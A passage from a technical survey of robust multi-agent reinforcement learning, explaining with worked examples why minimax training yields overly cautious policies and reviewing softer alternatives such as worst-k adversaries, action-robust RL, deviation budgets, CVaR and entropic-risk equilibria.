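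The adversaries in this comparison came from RMA3C's own training, so newly trained ones might expose further weaknesses in any of the four methods. The main results also omit RMA3C's score with accurate observations, which would have shown how much return it loses when there is no adversary.

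## Why minimax policies become too cautious

Minimax training gives up some return in exchange for protection, so a low nominal return doesn't prove that a policy is too cautious. The loss may be justified if it makes the policy safer under conditions that really occur. Calling the loss excessive requires specifying which conditions are plausible and comparing the policy with another.

### What counts as overly conservative

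Let $J(\pi,u)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under condition $u$, where a condition could be a kind of terrain or a partner's failure rate. Training guards against every condition in the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, but only those in a smaller set $\mathcal U_0$ are plausible in use. The policy $\pi$ is overly conservative if some other policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\operatorname*{avg}_{u\in\mathcal U_0}J(\pi',u)>\operatorname*{avg}_{u\in\mathcal U_0}J(\pi,u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{u\in\mathcal U_0}J(\pi',u)\ge\min_{u\in\mathcal U_0}J(\pi,u).$$

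The other policy has a higher average return across the plausible conditions, and its worst-case return across them is no lower. The average can weight likelier conditions more heavily.

Suppose a predator can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Dry ground | Wet ground | Sheet ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Brisk | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Fast | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Max-min over all three surfaces selects the slow policy. If the predator will never meet ice, that choice is overly conservative, because the brisk policy has the same worst case of 5 and averages 7 instead of 5. The fast policy also averages 7 but earns only 2 on wet ground, so choosing it over the slow policy means accepting a lower worst case for a higher average. If ice is plausible, neither alternative is evidence that the slow policy is too cautious.

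Finding a better policy proves excessive caution. Failing to find one proves little, since the better policy may be one that nobody has trained.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter comparison that requires no judgement about plausibility. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every condition in $\mathcal U$ and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The slow policy is best-effort because both alternatives do worse on ice.

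Minimax optimisation compares policies only by their worst-case return, so it treats a policy that returns 1 under both of two conditions as equal to one that returns 1 and 2. It can therefore choose the first, even though the second is never worse and sometimes better. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* makes this point about robust optimisation in general, with examples from portfolios, inventories and project management. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) finds that avoiding such dominated solutions can significantly improve results outside the worst case in a facility location problem.

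### Treating every agent as hostile

In a stag hunt, each hunter chooses between stag and hare. Hunting stag yields 4 if everyone does it and 0 if anyone deserts, while hunting hare always yields 3. A max-min hunter compares the worst-case payoffs, 0 for stag and 3 for hare, so it always picks hare, however reliable its partners are.

Now suppose the partners intend to hunt stag but each fails independently with probability 0.1. With $n$ hunters, stag is worth $4\times0.9^{\,n-1}$ on average:

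| Hunters | Chance that no partner fails | Value of stag | Value of hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 3.60 | 3 |
| 3 | 81.0% | 3.24 | 3 |
| 4 | 72.9% | 2.92 | 3 |
| 5 | 65.6% | 2.62 | 3 |

If failure rates from 0 to 10% are plausible, hunting hare is overly conservative in a team of two or three, because stag is worth more at every plausible rate. With four hunters, stag is worth less than hare at the highest rate, so the cautious choice is defensible. If partners fail only 1% of the time, stag is still better in teams of up to 29.

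The max-min choice also doesn't account for how many failures the team can tolerate. Suppose any three of the four hunters can bring down the stag. A hunter who stays then succeeds unless two or more partners fail, which makes stag worth 3.89. Hare is still the max-min choice because stag is scored as if all three partners desert, which has a probability of one in a thousand.

The *Mutual Information Regularization* paper attributes policies that are "overly pessimistic, or insufficiently robust" to this assumption, and Wang and Wu gave the same explanation for M3DDPG's poor score in cooperative navigation. M3DDPG weakens the assumption by using small perturbations, but the objective itself causes the caution, so a more accurate solver would only make the hunter more certain to choose hare.

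Team members can also coordinate poorly when each plans for a different worst case. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that if each member plans for the environment that is worst for itself, their choices may not add up to the best robust choice for the team. This is because the environment that hurts one member most may not be the one that hurts the team most. Qu and colleagues therefore base every member's values on a single worst case for the team.

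### Harm at every step

Even a small chance of harm adds up if the adversary can use it at every step. Contamination multiplies future value by an extra $1-\theta$ at each step. If the agent earns nothing more once it reaches the worst state, that state is worth zero and the extra factor is the only change to the backup. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) makes a similar assumption, that the lowest robust value across starting states is zero.

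With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\theta=0.05$, the effective discount factor is $0.99\times0.95=0.9405$. A discount factor $\gamma$ corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 17.

Suppose a team can either take a reward of 1 now or carry out a plan that gives a reward of 3 after thirty steps, and the game ends either way. The plan is nominally worth $3\times0.99^{30}$, or 2.22, but its value under the robust backup is only 0.48, because in this model the chance of getting through all thirty steps without harm is 21%. The team therefore takes the immediate reward.

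If there is instead a 5% chance that the simulator is wrong for the whole game, and the plan fails when it is wrong, the plan is still worth $0.95\times2.22=2.11$, more than twice the immediate reward. An objective that applies the 5% separately at each of the thirty steps counts the same uncertainty thirty times.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, attribute much of the conservatism of robust training to rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose new parameters at every step. In their example, a pendulum's mass and rod length are uncertain, so the controller prepares for both to keep changing. Their model limits how far the parameters can change from one step to the next, which suits gradual changes such as a rod that wears or stretches.

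*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) instead limits how many times nature may deviate from the expected model. If nature can contaminate only one step of the thirty-step plan, the plan keeps its value of 2.11. The team would switch to the immediate reward only if nature could contaminate sixteen or more steps.

### An adversary that sees the agent's move

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Three ways of writing the worst case give different values:

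$$\max_a\min_b Q(a,b)=-1,\qquad \max_\pi\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_b Q(a,b)\Big]=-1,\qquad \max_\pi\min_b\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(a,b)\big]=0 .$$

The left value is the same as in rock-paper-scissors for a player who must commit to one move, and the right value is the same as for a player who can randomise. In the middle expression, the opponent sees the result of the agent's coin toss before replying, so randomising doesn't help.

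This also affects choices outside the game. An agent that values the game at −1 will accept a loss of 0.5 to avoid playing. This is overly conservative, because choosing its moves with a fair coin would give it an average reward of zero against any opponent that cannot see the coin.

M3DDPG, unlike minimax-Q, has this problem. Making its actors stochastic would not be enough to fix it, because M3DDPG would still take the minimum after sampling their actions.

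The same distinction applies when nature chooses the dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), relates sets that are rectangular in states and actions to games of perfect information, where nature can respond to the agent's actual move, and s-rectangular sets to games where both sides move at once. In one of the notes' examples, an agent repeatedly leaves a starting state for either a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. One action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If nature can choose $p$ after seeing the action, the agent never reaches the good state. If nature has to choose one $p$ for both actions, the agent can reach the good state half the time by picking an action at random. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust models for single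 agents, says that s-rectangular sets generally lead to less conservative solutions.

Letting the adversary see the agent's move is reasonable if a real opponent can watch the agent and react before the agent changes course. It makes little sense for wind or friction, which do not respond to the agent's choice. The excess caution this causes also comes from the objective, because the order of moves is part of the problem given to the solver.

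### Opponents with goals of their own

A max-min agent assumes that others want to hurt it, but most opponents have goals of their own. Suppose an autonomous vehicle reaches a junction just before another car. If it drives on, the other driver can brake or cause a collision. The payoffs for the vehicle and the other driver are:

| Vehicle's choice | Other driver brakes | Other driver keeps going |
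|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |
| Wait | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |

Under max-min, the vehicle waits because the worst-case payoff is −10 for driving on and 1 for waiting. But once the vehicle has entered the junction, the other driver also loses 10 by refusing to brake. A driver who sees the vehicle and acts in their own interest will therefore brake, so driving on has a payoff of 4.

The other driver may be distracted, so relying entirely on their self-interest would be reckless. If they fail to brake with probability $p$, driving on has an expected payoff of $4-14p$, which is better than waiting if $p$ is below about 21%. If the payoff from a collision is −1,000 instead of −10, the limit falls to 0.3%. The agent therefore needs an estimate of how often others act against their own interests, but the max-min objective does not use one. *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space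 Coverage* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2020) studies a similar junction and limits the worst case to actions that fit a hypothesis about how the other driver behaves.

The worst-case assumption is even less realistic when the agents share a reward. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the resulting behaviour self-sabotage, because the adversary lowers its own reward to lower its partner's. Their example is a small cooperative game in which one of the adversary's actions gives both players −1 whatever the partner does. The adversary always picks that action, so its partner learns nothing.

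Lauffer and colleagues instead require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could play. This rules out the self-destructive action, which is never a best response, but the adversary can still choose an action that does not fit what its partner is doing. The partner can now learn to choose at random between two actions, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any adversary that meets the requirement. The requirement changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because hurting the other player is the same as helping oneself.

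Sensible partners can still lower a policy's score sharply. Lauffer and colleagues trained a policy for a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where it scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. They then found a partner that met their requirement ruling out sabotage but brought the score down to 4.6. The policy relied on the two cooks passing each other clockwise, and the new partner went counterclockwise. Ruling out sabotage therefore removes an unrealistic worst case, but training still has to correct serious coordination failures.

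### When the worst case is hopeless

If the adversary can ruin every policy equally, max-min has no reason to prefer one over another. Abate and colleagues show this with a problem that has two states. The agent earns nothing in the first state and 1 per step in the second, which it leaves with probability ½ at each step. From the first state, action $a_1$ leads to the second with probability $\xi$, and action $a_2$ with probability $2\xi$. Nature chooses $\xi$ between 0 and 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns from the first state are:

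| Value of $\xi$ | Always $a_1$ | Always $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.90 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

Action $a_2$ is better whenever $\xi$ is above zero. But in the worst case, $\xi$ is zero and the agent never leaves the first state, so every policy is max-min optimal. The gradient of the worst-case return is also zero, so the choice of action depends on the starting point and on noise in training. The resulting policy may look cautious, even though the objective gives cautious policies no higher value than others.

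A more accurate search for the worst case would not help and could even do harm, since a weak search that stopped at $\xi=0.1$ would still show that $a_2$ is better. This may be one reason approximate methods sometimes give useful policies when the uncertainty sets are much too large.

Abate and colleagues use the best-effort criterion to choose among policies that tie in the worst case. They prove that, under s-rectangularity, at least one worst-case-optimal policy is always best-effort, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation. The criterion can select $a_2$ here without weakening the worst-case guarantee, but it applies only to exact ties. If $a_1$ had a worst case of 0.001 and $a_2$ a worst case of 0, the method would have to choose $a_1$, however much more $a_2$ earned under other conditions.

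### Training that never reaches cooperation

A solver can also produce an overly cautious policy when a less cautious one scores better on the minimax objective. Suppose two robots must carry a heavy object for ten uninterrupted steps before they earn any reward. If an adversary disrupts each step with probability 0.3, they finish in only 2.8% of attempts. If the probability is 0.05, they finish in about 60%. The agents learn the value of cooperation only from successful attempts, so a strong adversary removes most of the experience they need. They may settle for a small, safe reward even if another policy would earn more against the same adversary.

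Methods that carry out the adversary's actions during training, such as RARL, have this problem directly. M3DDPG uses harmful actions only in its calculations, so the adversary cannot interrupt the agents' practice. But the same problem can arise indirectly if pessimistic values lead a hunter to choose hare, because the buffer then fills with hare hunts and the critic has little data to correct its low estimate of the value of hunting stag.

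Lauffer and colleagues show that training can fail completely in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and earn a reward when their colours match. In the version tested, neither agent can see where the other is. After training, the researchers froze each policy and trained new partners to exploit it. Some of these partners could sabotage the game. The others had to behave rationally and were trained either to minimise the policy's reward or to maximise its avoidable loss, which is the gap between its reward and what another policy would earn with the same partner.

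| Training method | Sabotaging partner | Rational partner, lowest reward | Rational partner, largest avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted adversary | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rational adversary | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Self-play, no adversary | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The unrestricted adversary collected no coins, and the policy trained with it earned nothing in training or later with any of the new partners. The policy trained with a rational adversary did far better with rational partners and no worse with a saboteur, so the unrestricted method's policy was overly conservative by the definition above and no more robust. Self-play did slightly better than the rational-adversary policy in one test with rational partners and much worse in the other, which suggests that training with a rational adversary did protect the policy.

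The hopeless objective and the lack of useful experience both contributed to this failure. Limiting the adversary early in training can restore useful experience without changing the final objective. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) does this by gradually making the training environments harder, and reports better results than robust and ordinary baselines on a single-agent and a multi-agent task.

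Other solver errors can reduce nominal return. The *Adversarial Regularization* paper compares two ways of training policies to withstand perturbations. In the ordinary version, the policy and the attack each update without anticipating the other's response. In the alternative, the policy's update accounts for how the attack will react. This made training more stable, and the resulting policies did better in lightly perturbed environments. The paper attributes the gain to a better fit to the training data, which suggests that the solver caused at least part of the original loss in return.

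Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, likewise argue that approximate adversaries leave blind spots that can make policies unstable or overly conservative. This is consistent with the finding that an incomplete search makes the worst case look too good, because that finding concerns the estimated value of a fixed policy. During training, an adversary stuck on one unusual attack can also determine what the agent practises. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, describe this case, where a single adversary stays in an unrealistic region and the agent becomes too cautious.

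Dong and colleagues' method suggests a way to tell whether excessive caution comes from the solver or the objective. They prove that replacing one learning adversary with several, and always using whichever is worst for the policy, leaves the set of max-min solutions unchanged. If this replacement alone raises nominal return, the solver was causing the problem. If the policy is still poor when the max-min problem is solved exactly, the cause must be the objective. In their example, the adversary can choose physically impossible conditions for a helicopter controller, and the better the controller handles those, the worse it may fly in real ones.

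### Nominal return as the radius grows

With an exact solver, a larger uncertainty set cannot raise the guaranteed return. The nominal return, however, changes only when the agent switches policies. The stag hunt with two hunters and the thirty-step plan show how abrupt this switch can be. In the hunt, $\theta$ is the chance of desertion, and in the plan it is the chance of contamination at each step.

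| Radius $\theta$ | Choice in the stag hunt | Nominal return | Choice with the delayed plan | Nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stag | 4 | plan | 2.22 |
| 0.02 | stag | 4 | plan | 2.22 |
| 0.05 | stag | 4 | immediate reward | 1 |
| 0.20 | stag | 4 | immediate reward | 1 |
| 0.30 | hare | 3 | immediate reward | 1 |

The hunter switches at a radius of 0.25 and loses a quarter of its nominal return, while the team with the delayed plan switches at about 0.026 and loses more than half. A radius that doesn't reduce nominal return in a short task can therefore reduce it severely in a long one, and an experiment that tests only a few radii could miss the drop.

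Few studies have measured this curve in multi-agent learning. The main comparisons of M3DDPG, ROMAX and R-MADDPG use one tuned setting for each method, so they show how large a loss can be (about 70% for R-MADDPG in keep-away) but not how it grows.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test, though with a single agent. The agent chooses between two slot machines, but its training data cover only one, which pays out half the time. It subtracts a penalty from each machine's estimated reward in proportion to the uncertainty of that estimate. The test varies the size of this penalty, and a larger penalty acts much like a larger radius for the uncertainty set. With no penalty, the agent tries the unknown machine and then settles on the better one, but with a large enough penalty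 it always uses the familiar machine.

Ni and colleagues found that the agent with no penalty did slightly worse when the unknown machine was poor and clearly better when it was good. A simple example shows why the gain was larger than the loss. Suppose the agent spends ten of its 100 turns on the unknown machine, then correctly chooses the better one. It averages 0.46 per turn if the unknown machine pays out 10% of the time and 0.90 if it pays out 90% of the time. The cautious agent averages 0.50 in both cases, so trying the machine risks 0.04 per turn for a possible gain of 0.40.

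Caution reduced performance less consistently on larger tasks. Across 33 datasets, Ni and colleagues' method without a penalty was about as good as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the data came from poor policies, which gave a cautious agent few examples of good behaviour to copy. These tasks have no opponents or teammates, and the agent can learn about its surroundings as it acts, so we cannot infer from them how quickly M3DDPG's nominal return would fall as $\alpha$ grows.

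Robust training sometimes improves nominal return, as RARL and CoDRA did on some tasks. The *Mutual Information Regularization* paper also reports slight gains in cooperative performance with a well-chosen setting, but its method trains without an adversary, so the result does not show that pessimism helps.

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), a study of when to move hospital patients into intensive care, states that no policy beats the best nominal policy in the nominal model, whatever the starting state. This general result explains the limit we met with RARL. It also holds in a game if the other agents' policies are fixed. Robust training can still improve nominal performance when ordinary training fails to find the best policy, but random disturbances or longer training might do the same.

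A robust policy can perform worse than the best nominal policy in simulation but better on a physical robot, because the robot does not behave exactly like the simulator. The robot's actual behaviour then belongs among the plausible conditions, so the policy's worse performance in simulation does not make it overly conservative.

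## Giving the worst case less weight

ROMAX softens the max-min criterion by mixing worst-case values with normal ones. The methods below also keep an adversary but average its worst attacks with milder ones, limit how often it acts, or penalise it for unlikely behaviour.

### Averaging over the worst few adversaries

Dong and colleagues train $m$ adversaries at once and maximise the agent's average return against the $k$ most harmful:

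$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\;\frac1k\sum_{i\in W_k(\theta)}R(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi_i$ are the parameters of the agent and of adversary $i$, $R$ is the agent's return, and $W_k(\theta)$ contains the $k$ adversaries against which that return is lowest. Setting $k=1$ gives the ordinary worst case, while $k=m$ gives the average over all $m$ adversaries, which Vinitsky and colleagues used to train their agents in 2020.

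Suppose policy A returns 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10 against five adversaries, and policy B returns 3, 3.5, 4, 4 and 4. The choice between them depends on $k$:

| Policy | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| B | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.50 | 3.63 | 3.70 |

B has the higher minimum, but A already has the higher average when $k$ is 2. Averaging helps when the uncertainty set includes conditions that will never occur, because one unrealistic adversary no longer determines the choice of policy by itself. However, the agent loses some protection against the single worst adversary. If that adversary turns out to be realistic, A earns 2 where B would have earned 3. The average also doesn't distinguish impossible conditions from harmful but possible ones, so if three of ten adversaries settle on impossible conditions and $k$ is 3, the agent trains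 only against those three.

The example treats the adversaries as fixed, but in Dong and colleagues' method they learn. If each adversary found the true worst case, the $k$ worst would all use the same attack, and their average would equal the minimum. Policy A's 3.5 would fall to 2 as soon as its second-worst adversary learned the worst one's attack. With a perfect search, the new objective is therefore the same as the max-min objective. Averaging reduces pessimism only while the adversaries are stuck in different local minima.

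Fixed adversaries would avoid this problem, but a fixed set may not contain a good approximation of the worst case. Dong and colleagues calculate how many random adversaries are enough. For example, if each has a 10% chance of being close enough to the worst case, a set of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one that is, and a set of 29 has a 95% chance. In practice nobody knows the chance for each adversary, so Dong and colleagues train the adversaries instead of fixing them.

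They tested the method on three simulated running robots, with ten adversaries and $k=3$. After training, they froze each policy and trained new adversaries against it. These are the normalised returns, averaged over ten seeds:

| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary (RARL) | Average of all ten | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
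| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, new adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker, new adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The worst-three policies did best against new adversaries on all three robots, although the scores varied widely on two of them. This is surprising, because the method is meant to put less weight on the worst case. With an exact solver, averaging could not improve the worst-case return, because plain max-min already maximises it. The gain in worst-case return must therefore come from better optimisation, such as a wider search by ten adversaries. A run with ten adversaries and $k=1$ would have shown how much the averaging contributed.

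The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. The table shows results for TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method. With PPO, a related method, training against a single adversary did just as well on Hopper (0.97 undisturbed for both approaches, and 0.88 versus 0.87 with a new adversary), but the worst-three policies still did better against new adversaries on the other two robots.

Each round of training updates only the three worst adversaries. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten instead, Hopper's return against a new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the agent could not even withstand the worst adversary from its training. Not updating most of the adversaries in each round may keep them varied.

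### An adversary that acts only sometimes

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, give the adversary control of a single agent's actions, but only some of the time. At each step the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses the action with probability $1-\alpha$, and the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ chooses it with probability $\alpha$:

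$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

The agent maximises its return under this mixture for the most harmful $\bar\pi$. If both sides play optimally, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a).$$

The agent's best action is now the one with the highest $Q$. The adversary affects the choice only through $Q$, by lowering the value of states in which one bad action would be disastrous.

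A robot can reach its goal in five steps along a cliff edge for a reward of 10, or by a safe detour for a reward of 8. One wrong step at the edge ends in a fall and a reward of zero. If each step goes wrong with probability $\alpha$, the expected reward for the edge is $10(1-\alpha)^5$, so the robot takes it if $\alpha$ is below about 4.4%. At $\alpha=0.1$ the expected reward falls to 5.9 and the robot takes the detour.

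Tessler and colleagues prove that this problem is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, the single-agent version of a robust Markov game. Its uncertainty set is small. A follow-up, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), notes a close relation to total-variation sets. Replacing an action with probability $\alpha$ moves at most $\alpha$ of the next-state probability, so the result always lies within a total-variation ball of radius $\alpha$. But the ball also includes jumps to distant states that no action could cause, like the remote disaster in the earlier predator example, while the action-robust adversary can only do what the agent could have done by mistake.

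The model also removes the advantage of an adversary that sees the agent's move, because the adversary's action replaces the agent's. The agent therefore gains nothing by hiding its choice, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a second version, the adversary blends its action with the agent's at every step, so the robot carries out $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, and the agent may need to randomise. Tessler and colleagues associate the first version with sudden pushes and the second with a constant force, such as extra weight.

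In both versions, harm can still add up over a long plan, though an interruption matters less if the agent can recover from it. The model also no longer protects against an adversary that acts at a rate above $\alpha$, or against events that the agent's own actions could not cause, such as a teammate deserting.

Tessler and colleagues prove that their algorithm for the first version converges to the max-min value on problems small enough to solve with exact tables. The proof does not cover their neural-network implementation. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, where the first version did best between 0.1 and 0.15, and then used 0.1 on the other simulated robots. In most tasks, both with and without disturbances, both versions beat DDPG, the same algorithm without an adversary. The first version did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole. They suggest that an $\alpha$ tuned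 on Hopper may not suit that task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance.

In a further experiment, the agent trained towards the same robust objective, but the adversary no longer interfered while the agent collected experience. The second version kept most of its advantage over DDPG, but the first lost its advantage, so some of the first version's benefit had come from the unusual situations the adversary forced the agent into. This fits the earlier explanation of RARL's gains in nominal return.

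### A budget of deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* limits how far harm can add up by capping the number of nature's deviations at $D$. The agent keeps track of $d$, the number of deviations nature has left, and works backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{q_t\big(s,d,a,p^0\big),\;\min_{p\in\mathcal U_s}q_t\big(s,d-1,a,p\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $q_t(s,d,a,p)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the expected value of the next state under the transition model $p$, with $d$ deviations left. In the first term, nature follows the nominal model $p^0$ and keeps its budget. In the second, it uses one deviation to choose the worst model in the set $\mathcal U_s$. When $d=0$, nature must follow the nominal model. A budget of zero gives ordinary planning, and a budget as large as the number of steps gives the fully pessimistic version. Computation grows roughly in proportion to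 $D$.

The calculation relies on the agent noticing each deviation after it happens. This assumption is reasonable for a storm or a market crash, but less so for a teammate whose behaviour has changed slightly. If the agent cannot see the deviations and they are fixed in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, but tractable when only the rewards are uncertain.

An estimate of how often deviations occur is enough to choose $D$. If they happen independently and their expected number is $\Lambda$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is no more than

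$$\Lambda+\tfrac13\log\tfrac1\delta\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,\Lambda}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For a 100-day process with a 2% chance of trouble each day, $\Lambda$ is 2 and the formula gives 6.6 at 95% confidence. A budget of six is enough (an exact calculation gives five), whereas the pessimistic plan allows for trouble on all 100 days. These budgets depend on deviations being independent, and a fault that causes one deviation may well cause the next.

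The paper's simulation models a shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on some days a rush brings twenty. Rushes occurred at random, and the simulation was run 100,000 times for each of three rush probabilities. With a budget close to the expected number of rushes, the shop did about as well as one that knew the probability and planned optimally for it. It did worse with a budget of zero and with a budget of 100, which is the fully pessimistic policy. In this test, that policy was therefore overly conservative by the definition given earlier, at least on average return.

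Once the budget is used up, the policy has no protection against further deviations. A shop with a budget of two that has already had two rushes orders as if a third were impossible. A real opponent could exploit this by causing two minor disturbances before a serious one. For smaller and more frequent errors, the paper lets each deviation use up a fraction of the budget in proportion to its size.

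### Risk measures

Counting deviations ignores how likely each one is. Risk measures instead start from a probability distribution over outcomes and put extra weight on the bad ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\beta$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. It also has an adversarial form,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb E_q[Z]\;:\;q(z)\le\frac{p(z)}{\beta}\ \text{for every outcome } z\Big\},$$

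in which the adversary may make any outcome up to $1/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the expected distribution $p$. At $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the worst possible outcome. If five fixed conditions are equally likely, the average of the worst two is CVaR at 40%.

In the earlier stag hunt with one partner who deserts 10% of the time, stag is worth 3.6 on average and hare is worth 3. At $\beta=0.5$, the average is taken over only the worst half of outcomes. That half contains all the desertions and four times as many successes, so stag is worth 3.2. The hunter switches to hare once $\beta$ falls below 0.4.

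Entropic risk replaces the fixed limit with a price. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use it to model how much a player fears deviations by the others. Player $i$ values its policy $\pi_i$ at

$$v_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\min_p\Big\{\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim p}\big[u_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})\big]+\frac1{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\pi_{-i})\Big\}=-\frac1\tau\log\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[e^{-\tau u_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})}\big],$$

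where $u_i$ is its payoff. The adversary chooses a distribution $p$ for the others' actions and pays for moving it away from their real policies $\pi_{-i}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures that distance. As $\tau$ approaches zero, deviating becomes too expensive and the ordinary average remains. As $\tau$ grows, the value approaches the worst case. In the same stag hunt:

| $\tau$ | Adversary's choice for the chance of desertion | Value of stag | Value of hare |
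|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 10% | 3.60 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 3.52 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 3.01 | 3 |
| 1 | 86% | 2.15 | 3 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.46 | 3 |

The hunter switches at a $\tau$ of about 0.51. If every payoff were ten times larger, it would switch at 0.051, so $\tau$, unlike CVaR's $\beta$, has to change with the units of reward.

Both measures address the assumption that everyone is hostile, because the adversary starts from what the others are expected to do. In entropic risk, the payoff $u_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})$ is also averaged over the player's own random choice, so the adversary cannot react to the outcome of that choice. In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin therefore still has a value of zero for any $\tau$.

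The player gives up a guaranteed minimum that holds whatever the others do. The formula for $v_i$ implies a weaker guarantee: if the others actually follow $p$, the expected payoff is at least $v_i-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\pi_{-i})/\tau$. For a hunter with $\tau=0.5$ whose partner deserts 30% of the time instead of the 10% assumed in $\pi_{-i}$, the bound for stag is 2.70 and the actual expected payoff is 2.80. If the partner always deserts, the bound is −1.6, which is too low to be useful. Neither this guarantee nor CVaR covers behaviour that has zero probability under $\pi_{-i}$.

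### Equilibria between cautious players

In a game, the distribution $\pi_{-i}$ is not given in advance, because the other players are choosing their policies too. Gonzales and colleagues therefore look for a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, a concept they take from a 2025 paper by Mazumdar and colleagues. It is a set of policies in which each player's policy satisfies

$$\pi_i^\star=\arg\max_{\pi_i}\Big\{v_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^\star)+\frac1{\epsilon_i}\mathcal H(\pi_i)\Big\},$$

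where $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of randomness. "Quantal response" means that players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. A small $\epsilon_i$ makes a player more random, and a large one makes it nearly rational. In a Markov game, each player applies a second risk measure to the next state, so it guards against the environment separately from the other players. With perfect rationality and no risk aversion, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

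The general definition allows other penalties. If the penalty is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, each player plans for the worst opponents in that set. Gonzales and colleagues use this kind of penalty to recover the strategically robust equilibrium proposed by Lanzetti and colleagues in 2025, whose sets are balls around the other players' equilibrium strategies. This equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium when the radius is zero and the max-min solution when the radius is large enough. However, Gonzales and colleagues' existence and stability results do not cover penalties that jump from zero to infinity.

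Their algorithm learns $Q$ as a linear function of $d$ features. In every episode it works backwards through the $H$ steps, solves for the equilibrium of each one-round game, and adds a bonus to actions it knows little about. They bound its regret, which is the sum over $K$ episodes of the most that any player could have gained by changing its policy. If the equilibrium and risk calculations are exact, the bound grows in proportion to

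$$B\sqrt{K d^3H^3},\qquad B=H\Big(1+\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\epsilon}\Big),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, and the number of states does not appear. Errors in the calculations add a constant amount per episode.

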